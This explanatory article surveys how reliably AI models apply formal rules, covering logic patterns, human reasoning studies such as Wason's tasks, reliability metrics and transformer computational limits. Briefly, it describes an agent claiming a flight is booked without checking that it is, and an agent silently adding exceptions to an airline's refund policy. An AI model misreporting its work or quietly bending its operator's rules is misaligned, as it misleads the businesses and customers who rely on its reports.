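# Whether AI systems reliably apply formal rules, hypotheses and counterfactuals in practice

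## What formal reasoning is, and what applying it reliably means

Formal reasoning follows rules that depend on the form of a statement and not on its subject. Logic and mathematics are the purest examples, but people also reason formally when they check a case against a written regulation, test a guess, or work out what would have happened had they acted differently. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now do a great deal of it. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, in a single attempt. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), by John Pavlus in Quanta Magazine, compares that result with experiments by Apple researchers in which the accuracy of such models collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI attributes the collapse to a quirk of training in models that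 are now obsolete.

A system can solve a very hard problem once and still often fail at easy ones. So it helps to ask which rule the system applied, how often it applies that rule, and whether the rule or something else produced the answer.

### Validity and the forms of inference

Whether a formal rule applies to a case depends on the case's form, not its subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives an example: if we charge high fees for university, only the rich will enrol; we do charge high fees; therefore only the rich will enrol. Someone who knows nothing about universities can see that the conclusion follows, and it would follow just as well in an argument of the same form about rain and wet streets.

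An argument is valid when its form guarantees that true premises lead to a true conclusion. A valid argument can still have a false conclusion if a premise is false. For example, high fees might put nobody off, which would make the first premise false but leave the argument valid. Some inferences are certain but don't meet the condition about form. If Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son, then Peter must be Greg's cousin, but this follows from the meanings of the family words. Philosophers call this a material inference. The distinction matters for testing, because a system trained on a great deal of text might get a familiar argument right from knowing its subject, without grasping its form.

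Three patterns come up again and again. Two are valid and one is a fallacy.

| Name | Pattern | Example | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | If p then q; p; so q | If it rained, the street is wet. It rained. So the street is wet. | Yes |
| Modus tollens | If p then q; not q; so not p | If it rained, the street is wet. The street is dry. So it did not rain. | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | If p then q; q; so p | If it rained, the street is wet. The street is wet. So it rained. | No |

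A burst pipe can leave the street wet on a dry day, and that one counterexample is enough to show that the third pattern is invalid. People also make mistakes with these patterns, and they find modus tollens harder than modus ponens.

### Hypotheses and counterfactuals

A hypothesis is a proposed rule that may explain what somebody has seen. Suppose a commuter's bus was late on two rainy mornings, and she supposes that it runs late when it rains and only then. Testing the hypothesis means looking for observations that could show it is wrong. An on-time bus in the rain would refute it by modus tollens: the hypothesis predicted a late bus, the bus was not late, so the hypothesis is false (assuming her watch was right). Concluding from a third late bus in the rain that the hypothesis is true would be affirming the consequent. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, a study of how students discover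 rules, states that such a success can at most make the hypothesis plausible. The commuter also has to check on a dry morning, because if the bus is in fact late every day, she will never find out by checking only when it rains.

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, with everything unaffected by the change held fixed. An example is "If Anna had left home ten minutes earlier, she would have caught the train." To judge this claim, a listener changes the time Anna left, keeps the timetable and the length of her walk the same, and works out when she would have reached the station. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which facts the change would affect, and there is an exact procedure for this when the causes are known.

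### Language models, agents and proof assistants

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. It produces an answer one piece of text at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

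In 2022 researchers found that models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt contained worked examples, or just an instruction to think step by step. The text a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024.

An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps, using tools such as a search engine, a programming environment or an airline's booking system, and reading the results. Ordinary software, called a harness, passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, testing an agent always means testing the harness and the model together.

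A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, that accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules. Logicians have long treated a proof as a series of small steps, each justified by a basic principle of inference, and a proof assistant checks those steps mechanically. The result does not depend on whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus uses Lean to check proofs in this way. According to Bubeck, OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem came from the model's own chain of thought.

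### Applying a rule and agreeing with it

Applying a rule requires that the rule produce the behaviour, so that a different rule would have produced different behaviour. Agreeing with the rule is not enough, since a person can agree that drivers should stop at red lights and then drive through one. *Understanding "Rules"* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) gives two examples of behaviour that fits a rule without following it. Planets move in accordance with physical laws but do not use those laws to determine their paths. Similarly, a driver who stops at a red light only because the colour intrigues her does what the traffic code requires without following it. An observer could not tell her from a law-abiding driver, but if the law changed the stop signal to blue, she would still stop at red while the law-abiding driver would begin to stop at blue.

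The same difficulty arises when English speakers form the past tense of new verbs, usually by adding "-ed". They may be following a rule, or they may inflect each new verb like the known verb that sounds most similar, and Hahn and Chater note that the two methods might work equally well. Psychologists have argued for decades over which kind of account fits human reasoning. *The case for rules in reasoning* (Smith, Langston and Nisbett, 1992) proposed eight criteria for telling whether people use abstract rules, and found substantial evidence that they use several, including modus ponens.

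A philosophical puzzle raises further doubt about inferring a rule from right answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) traces it to Ludwig Wittgenstein and to Saul Kripke's 1982 book on him. If someone has always added correctly but never with a number as large as 57, her past sums fit both addition and a made-up operation, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about her past makes 125, rather than 5, the right answer to 68 plus 57. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the puzzle to language models and argue that a benchmark, being a finite list of cases, cannot by itself show that a model has acquired the rule that governs the next case. The sceptic's argument applies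 equally to people, so it is not evidence that models in particular lack rules, but it does give testers a good reason to pick cases where the rival rules give different answers.

Barman and colleagues also examined how models reached their answers. They wrote out a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked each model to apply it, recording every intermediate state. Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right but executed the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90. It presumably reached the other 66 right answers partly through ways of adding it had learned in training. Qwen3-32B is a modest system by the standards of late 2026, so the best models may perform quite differently. Still, its results clearly show that the number of right answers can be a misleading measure of how reliably a model follows the rule in the prompt.

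Models often state a rule explicitly in their chain of thought, but researchers disagree about how far to trust this as evidence that the model applied the rule. Quanta Magazine reports that Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct intermediate steps with wrong or irrelevant ones and saw no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. A team from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found that between 30% and 60% of the steps in some open reasoning models had minimal causal effect on the answers. Checking whether a model used a rule it stated therefore requires a separate test. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models, so outsiders cannot easily repeat such experiments on those models.

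### Four achievements

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly. He may not think of the right maxim when he needs it, may not see that it fits the position, or may not know how to apply it. More maxims would not help, because he would have to apply those too.

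Ryle makes the same point about logic with an example adapted from a Lewis Carroll puzzle. A pupil understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds a premise stating that if the other premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts it but still cannot see that the conclusion follows. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is an ability rather than knowledge of another fact. Philosophers still argue about this, though the bad chess player is a problem for testers whichever side is right. Jason Stanley replied in 2011 that knowledge of facts can inform behaviour without deliberation, which would prevent the regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* objects that such replies leave the supposed inner knowledge with nothing to explain.

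For an AI agent the stages are easiest to see in a concrete job. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, describe a customer who wants to switch a flight to another city. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic-economy bookings and rules out cancelling them more than 24 hours after purchase. To handle the request, an agent may need four different achievements:

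1. Stating the rule. Asked about the policy, the agent answers that basic-economy bookings cannot be changed.
2. Recognising that it applies. The agent looks up the reservation and identifies it as basic economy, bought 21 hours ago.
3. Deriving the right conclusion. No change is possible, but there is still time to cancel. This is modus ponens with an airline ticket in it.
4. Acting on that conclusion. Once the customer agrees, the agent cancels the booking, and it never calls the tool that changes flights.

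Any of these can fail while the others hold. Barman and colleagues had models write a general formula for a school word problem, then apply their own formula to a matching problem with new numbers. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 of 214 problems and got the matching answer right for 181 of those. With the same formulas on an extended range of numbers, it got 90 right, so it often failed to derive the result of a rule it had stated correctly.

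Recognition can also fail on its own. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) concerns documents that give a word a special meaning outside the passage in question, as contracts often do. A model may be able to apply such a definition without knowing when to look for one. In a check on contract questions with the model GPT-5.6-terra, adding the contract's own definition corrected more answers than it spoiled, but about half of the original errors remained, so the missing definition explained only some of them.

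Evaluations need to measure what an agent does separately from what it reports, because the two can differ. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that ends by saying a flight is booked. The evaluation should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

### Competence and performance

A system that fails at one of these stages may lack the ability, or may have it and have failed to use it this time. The standard terms in linguistics for this difference are competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance, the use of it in actual situations. Noam Chomsky separated the two in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* in 1965. People who know English still make false starts, break its rules and change plans as they speak, because of memory limits and distraction. Chomsky added that speakers' own reports about their competence may be wrong, which is a reason not to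 rely on asking a model what it can do. Ryle would have accepted this point about self-reports but not Chomsky's theory. He dismissed as a "shuffle" the idea that a skilled performer knows unstated rules "implicitly", and Chomsky's competence is mostly knowledge of that kind.

An AI system's competence is what it can do in principle, and its performance is what it does on a given occasion. Neither is a sure guide to the other. A system may fail because of confusing wording or too little room to write, and it may succeed by a lucky guess. Blaming every failure on performance would make a claim of competence impossible to refute. Anyone who makes that claim should therefore name the conditions under which the system would succeed, such as clearer wording or more time, and test it under them. An airline that hands its bookings to an agent depends on the agent's performance, whatever its competence.

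### Reliability over repeated attempts

Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta that people want an AI system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls it reasoning. Two measures of reliability are in common use. Programmers who test code-writing models report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For jobs like customer service, Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

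If every attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. With one attempt the two are equal. With eight they can be very far apart:

| Success rate per attempt | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | above 99.99% | about 17% |
| 95% | almost 100% | about 66% |
| 99% | almost 100% | about 92% |

A system that succeeds four times in five looks almost perfect if it has to succeed only once in eight tries, but poor if it has to succeed all eight times.

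In practice nobody knows p, so testers run each task n times, count c successes, and calculate the share of possible groups of k runs that would have passed. If an agent succeeds in 8 runs out of 10, those ten runs form 45 pairs. Both runs succeed in 28 of the pairs, so pass^2 is 62%. At least one run succeeds in all but one of the pairs, so pass@2 is 98%.

Benchmarks then average these figures over many tasks, which can hide differences between tasks. If an agent always succeeds on 80% of its tasks and always fails on the rest, its average success rate, pass@8 and pass^8 are all 80%, because repeating a task never changes the result. Real agents fall somewhere between this case and the one in the table. When Yao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024, it succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of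 success, pass^8 would have been near 2%. Much of the unreliability must therefore have come from particular tasks, while GPT-4o succeeded at others nearly every time.

Which figure matters depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. A mathematician with a proof assistant can let a model try a hundred times and throw away the ninety-nine bad proofs, so pass@k is the fair measure and failures waste only computing time. A customer-service agent's mistakes can't be discarded this way, because each wrong cancellation takes effect before anyone checks it.

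## Studies of how people reason with rules and hypotheses

### Formal operations

People also fail to apply rules they know, and psychologists tested this long before language models existed. Researchers now give models several of the same tests.

In the 1950s the Swiss psychologists Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget proposed that children's thinking develops in stages. They thought that from about the age of eleven it can reach the last stage, formal operations, in which a person reasons about possibilities as well as about things in view. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) treats this theory as a clear example of the view that people apply general rules to a problem's structure, whatever its content.

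In Inhelder and Piaget's pendulum task, the experimenter gives a child a weight on a string and asks what makes it swing faster or slower. The child can change the length of the string, the weight, the height of release and the force of the push. A younger child may shorten the string and swap the weight at the same time, see the pendulum speed up, and conclude that the weight made the difference. An adolescent who has reached formal operations changes one factor at a time, holding the rest fixed, and finds that only the length matters.

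Later research found that many adults don't reason this way consistently. University students tended to do better on such problems when the material came from their own subject, and in 1972 Piaget conceded that adults might reach formal operations only in fields they know well. A mechanic who isolates one fault at a time in an engine may still change her diet, sleep and exercise in the same week and then decide that the diet cured her headaches.

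### The selection task

In 1966 Peter Wason, a psychologist at University College London, devised a puzzle that became one of the most studied in the psychology of reasoning. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 2 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants have to say which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

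| Card | Could the hidden side break the rule? | Turn it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, if it is an odd number | Yes |
| K | No, because the rule covers only vowels | No |
| 2 | No, because the rule allows a vowel or a consonant here | No |
| 7 | Yes, if it is a vowel | Yes |

Only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule, so the answer is A and 7. Choosing A takes modus ponens (the card has a vowel, so it should have an even number), and choosing 7 takes modus tollens (the card has no even number, so it should have no vowel). In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) write that under 10% of people choose correctly. In results that Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird published in 1970, 46% of participants chose A and 2, 33% chose A alone, and 4% chose A and 7.

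Changing the subject of the rule can make the problem much easier. In *Natural and contrived experience in a reasoning problem*, Wason and Shapiro (1971) gave one group of students a version about everyday journeys, and 10 out of 16 solved it, compared with 2 out of 16 given abstract material. In a separate experiment, they let students experience the logical structure of the problem beforehand, which mostly did not help. A year later, other researchers reported good results in Britain with a rule about the postage on sealed and unsealed envelopes. However, *Psychology Classics* (2012) recounts that Richard Griggs and James Cox failed to reproduce either result with American students in 1982. Britain had charged less for unsealed mail, so some of the British participants may have remembered how the rule worked instead of reasoning it out.

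Deontic rules, which are about what must or may be done, have given steadier results. Abe and colleagues use the example that if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves. People are more likely to pick the right cards for this rule, "blood" and "no gloves", than for the abstract version. Most people also find it easy to check a rule that beer drinkers must be over 18. They look at the beer drinker's age and at what the 16-year-old is drinking.

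This success may not carry over to hypothesis testing, though. A nurse without gloves breaks the hospital's rule, but the rule still stands. A vowel with an odd number behind it shows that Wason's rule is false. In the nurse version people are enforcing a rule that they accept, and in the abstract version they are asking whether a rule is true. The same two cards are correct in both, but people could be good at the first job and bad at the second. (Abe and colleagues found that language models, too, do better with deontic rules.)

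### Confirmation bias and matching bias

Wason attributed the usual choice of A and 2 to confirmation bias, a tendency to look for evidence that supports a rule. A vowel with an even number behind it would support this one. Jonathan Evans later proposed a simpler explanation called matching bias, in which people pick the cards that the rule mentions. The rule mentions vowels and even numbers, so they pick A and 2.

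Both explanations predict the same choice for the original rule. Adding "not" to the rule makes their predictions differ, because a negation changes which cards would support the rule without changing which cards it mentions.

| Rule | Correct | Confirmation bias predicts | Matching bias predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| If vowel, then even | A, 7 | A, 2 | A, 2 |
| If vowel, then not even | A, 2 | A, 7 | A, 2 |
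| If not vowel, then even | K, 7 | K, 2 | A, 2 |
| If not vowel, then not even | K, 2 | K, 7 | A, 2 |

Abe and colleagues review experiments in which people given a rule like "if vowel, then not even" still tend to choose A and 2. This favours matching, the explanation that people choose the cards the rule mentions. A and 2 are the correct choices for this version, so people get it right through the same habit that makes them fail the original. A tester who used only this version would conclude that they reason well.

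Matching may not fully explain which cards people choose. In most versions of the task, the cards express a negation only implicitly. A card might show a 7, for example, rather than the words "not an even number". Stahl, Klauer and Erdfelder (2008) compared such cards with ones that stated the negation explicitly. Matching bias was robust with the implicit cards and smaller with the explicit ones, but it did not disappear, as it had in earlier studies. So some people probably fail because they don't recognise the 7 as a case the rule is about. Recognising such cases is the second of the four achievements in the airline example.

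### The 2-4-6 task

In the selection task the experimenter supplies the hypothesis, but in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) had people come up with their own. He told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. They had to discover the rule by writing down further sets of three numbers, with their reasons, and after each set he told them whether it fitted. They were asked to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, he told them so, and they carried on for up to 45 minutes.

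The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Wason chose 2, 4, 6 because it suggests narrower rules, such as "goes up by two". Every set that goes up by two also fits the real rule, so someone who believes the narrower rule and tests only sets that follow it, such as 8, 10, 12, will always be told that they fit.

Six of the 29 students announced the correct rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced a rule. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the task for language models, reports that 21 of the students had found the correct rule by the end.

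Wason counted how many of each student's sets conflicted with the reasons they had given and how many agreed. The ratio of conflicting to agreeing sets averaged 1.79 for the students who were right first time and 0.24 for those who were wrong.

Two students' record sheets show the difference. One woman tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5, and announced that each number was two more than the last. When told this was wrong, she announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. Her next two rules were close to rewordings of the same idea, and she got the answer on her fifth announcement, after trying 1, 4, 9. Another student also began with even numbers but soon tried 6, 4, 2, which did not fit, and then 8, 54, 98 and 1, 17, 23, which did. She announced the correct rule on her first attempt, after nine minutes.

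Wason concluded that "very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs" when a problem doesn't look scientific, which is somewhat stronger than his evidence supports. His instructions asked students to use as few sets of numbers as possible, which may have encouraged some of them to announce a rule early. Students whose first rule was wrong had tried 3.7 sets on average, against 8 for those whose first rule was right. Wason also pointed out that students used to number-series puzzles might expect only one rule to fit. But he noted that neither this expectation nor a wish to finish the session quickly could easily explain the nine students who announced two or more wrong rules, since by then they knew that a rule could fit every set and still be wrong.

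### When a positive test can falsify

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that Wason had confused testing cases you expect to fit your hypothesis with trying to protect it. They called the first a positive test strategy and showed that whether it can expose a mistake depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth.

Suppose your hypothesis is that the numbers go up by two. A positive test is a set you expect to fit, such as 1, 3, 5, and a negative test is one you expect not to fit.

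| True rule | Can a positive test refute "goes up by two"? | Can a negative test? |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | No | Yes, for example 2, 4, 7 |
| Three even numbers | Yes, for example 1, 3, 5 | Yes, for example 4, 6, 2 |
| Consecutive even numbers, increasing | Yes, for example 1, 3, 5 | No |

The top row shows Wason's task, where positive tests can never reveal the error. With the rule in the bottom row, a student who tried only sets that broke her own hypothesis would never learn that it was wrong.

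Klayman and Ha also argued that positive tests are often more likely than negative tests to expose a mistaken hypothesis. Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 have a disease, and a doctor's hypothesis about who is at risk also picks out 100 people, of whom 60 are ill. The hypothesis wrongly includes 40 healthy people and misses 40 sick ones. A positive test, which checks someone in the risk group, has a 40% chance of finding a mistake. A negative test, which checks someone outside it, has a chance of 40 in 900, or about 4%. In general, if the share of cases the hypothesis picks out equals the true share, *p*, a positive test is (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to refute the hypothesis as a negative test. This ratio is nine in the example, and it is greater than one whenever *p* is less than half.

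The argument holds only if the hypothesis is about as broad as the true rule. "Goes up by two" is far too narrow, since it covers only a tiny share of the sets that increase. People usually can't tell in advance whether their hypothesis is too narrow or too broad, and Klayman and Ha accepted that they may keep using positive tests where these work badly. Far more participants solved the task in 1980, when Ryan Tweney and colleagues told them that every set was either "DAX" (increasing) or "MED" (everything else). They made even fewer negative tests than usual, but they looked for both rules, and a positive test of a guess about MED could expose a mistake about DAX.

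### Belief bias

Content often helps people in the selection task, but Evans and colleagues showed that it can also hinder reasoning. They gave students arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion necessarily followed, assuming the premises were true. They varied whether the conclusion was believable independently of whether the argument was valid.

The premises that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. They do not imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, though that is plainly true, because the premises would still hold if the only addictive things in the world were expensive cigarettes.

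The table gives the share of conclusions that students accepted in each of the three experiments.

| Conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they were valid. The effect of believability was smaller but still large in the later experiments, even though the instructions in the third stressed that students should say yes only if the conclusion followed logically. Validity also affected students' answers, especially when the conclusion was hard to believe.

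Each student in the third experiment saw two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one of them, 9 also accepted the other. Of the 16 who rejected that one, 8 accepted the other. Only 9 of the 32 students got both right, about as many as coin-tossing would give. The same student might follow the logic on one problem and her beliefs on the next, so the students did not divide into logical people and prejudiced people.

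The students also explained their answers aloud. In the second experiment, 24 of the 29 students who accepted the valid but unbelievable conclusion mentioned both premises, compared with 1 of the 19 who rejected it. These explanations might reveal how the students reasoned, or they might justify answers reached some other way, and Evans and colleagues thought that both happened. It is similarly uncertain whether a language model's chain of thought shows how the model reached its answer.

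In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations for why logic affects people's judgments more when a conclusion is unbelievable. People may accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. Or they may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. An invalid conclusion can be consistent with the premises, and someone who thinks that is enough may decide by whether they believe the conclusion.

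### Rival explanations

Psychologists have proposed at least 16 theories of the selection task alone. *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses* groups them by whether they are based on meaning, formal rules, content-specific rules, heuristics, probabilities or neural models. Most of the debate has been between a few broad views.

Supporters of mental logic hold that the mind contains formal rules of inference, including modus ponens. They attribute errors to missing rules or to steps people don't take. On this view, modus tollens takes several steps: a person supposes there is a vowel behind the 7, infers that the number must be even, and notices the contradiction. So someone who doesn't make that supposition won't turn the card. This explains why the 7 is hard, but the theory alone doesn't explain why the equivalent choice is easy when the rule is about a nurse's gloves.

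Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models explains reasoning without formal rules. It holds that people imagine the possibilities a statement allows, and to save effort they start with only the obvious one. "If vowel, then even" brings to mind a card with a vowel and an even number, so they choose A, or A and 2. To see why the 7 matters, they also have to imagine a card that would break the rule.

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people learn pragmatic schemas, which are rules for types of situation. In the permission schema, for example, someone must meet a condition before doing something. A schema is more general than a memory of one law but less general than logic. The permission schema explains the results for drinking ages and nurses well, but it is less able to explain those for Wason and Shapiro's journeys, where nobody needed permission. Leda Cosmides and John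 Tooby went further and argued that evolution equipped people to detect cheats, though a 2011 study with 112 participants found that general intelligence predicted performance on their problems too.

In dual-process theories, a quick, intuitive response competes with slower deliberation. Intuition favours the matching card or the believable conclusion, and deliberation sometimes corrects it. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* describes current theories of belief bias as dual-process theories. They fit the students who followed logic on one problem and belief on the next, but a theory can fit almost any result unless it predicts when deliberation will override intuition.

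A meta-analysis by Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Johnson-Laird combined mental models with dual processes. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) summarises its claim that people select cards that match the hypothesis when they rely on intuition, and potential counterexamples when they deliberate. Ragni and his colleagues concluded that their analysis of 228 experiments eliminated all but one of the 15 later theories. An earlier version, *The Wason Selection Task*, compared the real experiments with 10,000 simulated ones and found that people don't choose each card independently of the others, which counts against any theory that assumes they do. *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020) records critics' replies that the winning model often fails to fit the data, that its parameters can't be determined, and that the field is "still far from a much-needed theoretical winnowing".

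In 1994, Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater questioned whether the usual choice is a mistake. They argued that people treat the cards as a sample from a larger world and pick the ones from which they should learn most about it. Suppose you suspect that a berry always causes a rash. About 2% of people have eaten the berry, and 5% have a rash. If you are right, 40% of the people with a rash will have eaten it. If berries and rashes are unrelated, only 2% will have. You can therefore learn a fair amount by asking someone with a rash. Among people without a rash, the share who have eaten the berry is zero if you are right and 2% if you are wrong, so you could ask dozens of them and learn very little. The person with the rash corresponds to the 2 card, which cannot disprove the rule, and the person without one corresponds to the 7.

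This is a good defence of what people do outside the laboratory, but a less convincing account of the puzzle, because Wason asked about four cards, and nothing behind the 2 can make the rule false. Evans et al. (2015) object more broadly in *Uncertain deduction* that tasks match real reasoning poorly when they require people to assume the premises and call every statement true or false. People told that Lisa studies late in the library if she has an essay, and that she has one, conclude that she will be there. Many withdraw that conclusion when they are also told that she studies late if the library stays open. This is an error in classical logic, since the first two statements still entail the conclusion, but it is sensible in ordinary life because the library may be closed.

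The dispute affects how to score an AI system. An agent that adds exceptions to an airline's refund policy without saying so may be reasoning much as a sensible person does about Lisa and still be breaking the policy.

### Comparing people and machines fairly

The human results also affect how a machine's score should be interpreted. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", which is judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what people can do. A model that solved half of a set of abstract selection tasks would do far better than most students, even though it would be very unreliable by the standard of logic.

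Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons between humans and machines should allow for the different constraints on each. For example, babies seem to drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity, since they look longer at an object that floats without support. Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. His examples come mostly from image recognition. Some networks that had to choose from a fixed list of labels called a pattern of meaningless stripes a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from such labels, they tended to agree with the machine more often than chance would predict.

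Sometimes people and machines still differ after the test has been checked for unfairness. Nine image networks remained at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial, and Firestone could find no unfairness in the test to explain it. Those networks are old now, but checking the test for unfairness still applies as a method.

In Wason's 2-4-6 task, for instance, students had reason to use few tests and were supposed to announce a rule only when confident. In the version that Jhaveri and colleagues gave to language models, the model had 45 turns, had to guess a rule before every test, and succeeded if any guess was correct. A model's success rate on that version is therefore better compared with Wason's 21 out of 29 than with his 6.

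## Theoretical limits on what models can compute and what tests can show

Any test of a person or a model covers a limited number of problems, but mathematicians can sometimes prove that networks of a certain design cannot apply a rule to every case, however well developers train them. Kripke's puzzle about addition points to a limit on tests, because no number of right answers can establish which rule produced them.

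### A fixed number of layers

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every token a weighted average of information from itself and the tokens before it, and a small network then processes each token separately. The output of the last layer determines the next token.

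Developers choose the number of layers when they design the network, so easy and hard questions go through the same number of layers before the first token of the answer appears. A longer question takes more computation because it has more tokens, but each layer processes all of them at once, so the number of sequential steps stays the same.

In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey what transformers can compute by comparing them with circuits. A circuit consists of gates, each of which turns some ones and zeros into a single one or zero. A majority gate, for example, gives 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve. Constant depth means that the longest path through the circuit doesn't grow with the input's length, though the number of gates can grow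 up to some fixed power of that length.

A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that the precision of its numbers, in bits, grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. The proof builds a small circuit for each part of each layer and joins these circuits into one. The combined circuit has constant depth because the number of layers is constant, and it needs majority gates to compute attention's averages. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to precision far beyond practical levels, so more exact arithmetic is unlikely to remove this limit.

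*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) links this limit to parallelism, the design's main advantage. Developers can train transformers on enormous amounts of text because so much of the work happens in parallel, but any other equally parallel design will probably have similar limits.

### Composing permutations

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses a rearrangement task as a simple model of keeping track of anything that changes, such as the variables in a running program. The task can be pictured as five cups in a row, A B C D E, and a list of instructions for rearranging them. Each instruction is a permutation, and the task is to work out the final order of the cups. For example, swapping the first and third cups gives C B A D E, and then moving the last cup to the front gives E C B A D. The order of the instructions matters, because following these two in the opposite order gives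 B A E C D.

Applying the instructions one at a time takes one step per instruction. A faster method merges neighbouring instructions in pairs, so each round halves the length of the list. This reduces 1,000 instructions to a single permutation in ten rounds, and a million in 20. The task is therefore in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows like the logarithm of the input's length. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so even if each layer performs several rounds, a long enough list needs more rounds than the model can perform.

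With two cups, the shortcut is to count the swaps and check whether the number is odd. No shortcut is known for five cups, and a 1986 result by David Barrington explains why finding one would be surprising. As *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) states it, the five-object task is NC¹-complete, meaning that very simple circuits can convert any problem in NC¹ into it. If TC⁰ contained this task, it would contain all of NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. Most complexity theorists believe they are different. If they are, no transformer that answers immediately can compose lists of every length correctly.

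The theorem concerns lists of every length. A transformer with enough layers could do the task for lists of up to 100 instructions, and the theorem doesn't predict the length at which a particular model will fail. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) trained several kinds of network on a version of the task. Recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a running record, learned it with a single layer and handled long lists. Transformers showed the expected limits, and so did S4 and Mamba, two newer designs that were also supposed to keep a running record.

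### What a chain of thought adds

A chain of thought loosens the limit because each token the model writes becomes input for the next one. In the cups example, the model can write down the new arrangement after each instruction. A few layers can work out each arrangement from the previous one and the next instruction, so n instructions take about n lines. The work per token is still fixed, but the number of consecutive steps grows with the amount of text.

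The strongest result in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) is that transformers with chains of thought of polynomial length can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Polynomial length here means n², n³ or some other fixed power of the input's length, n.

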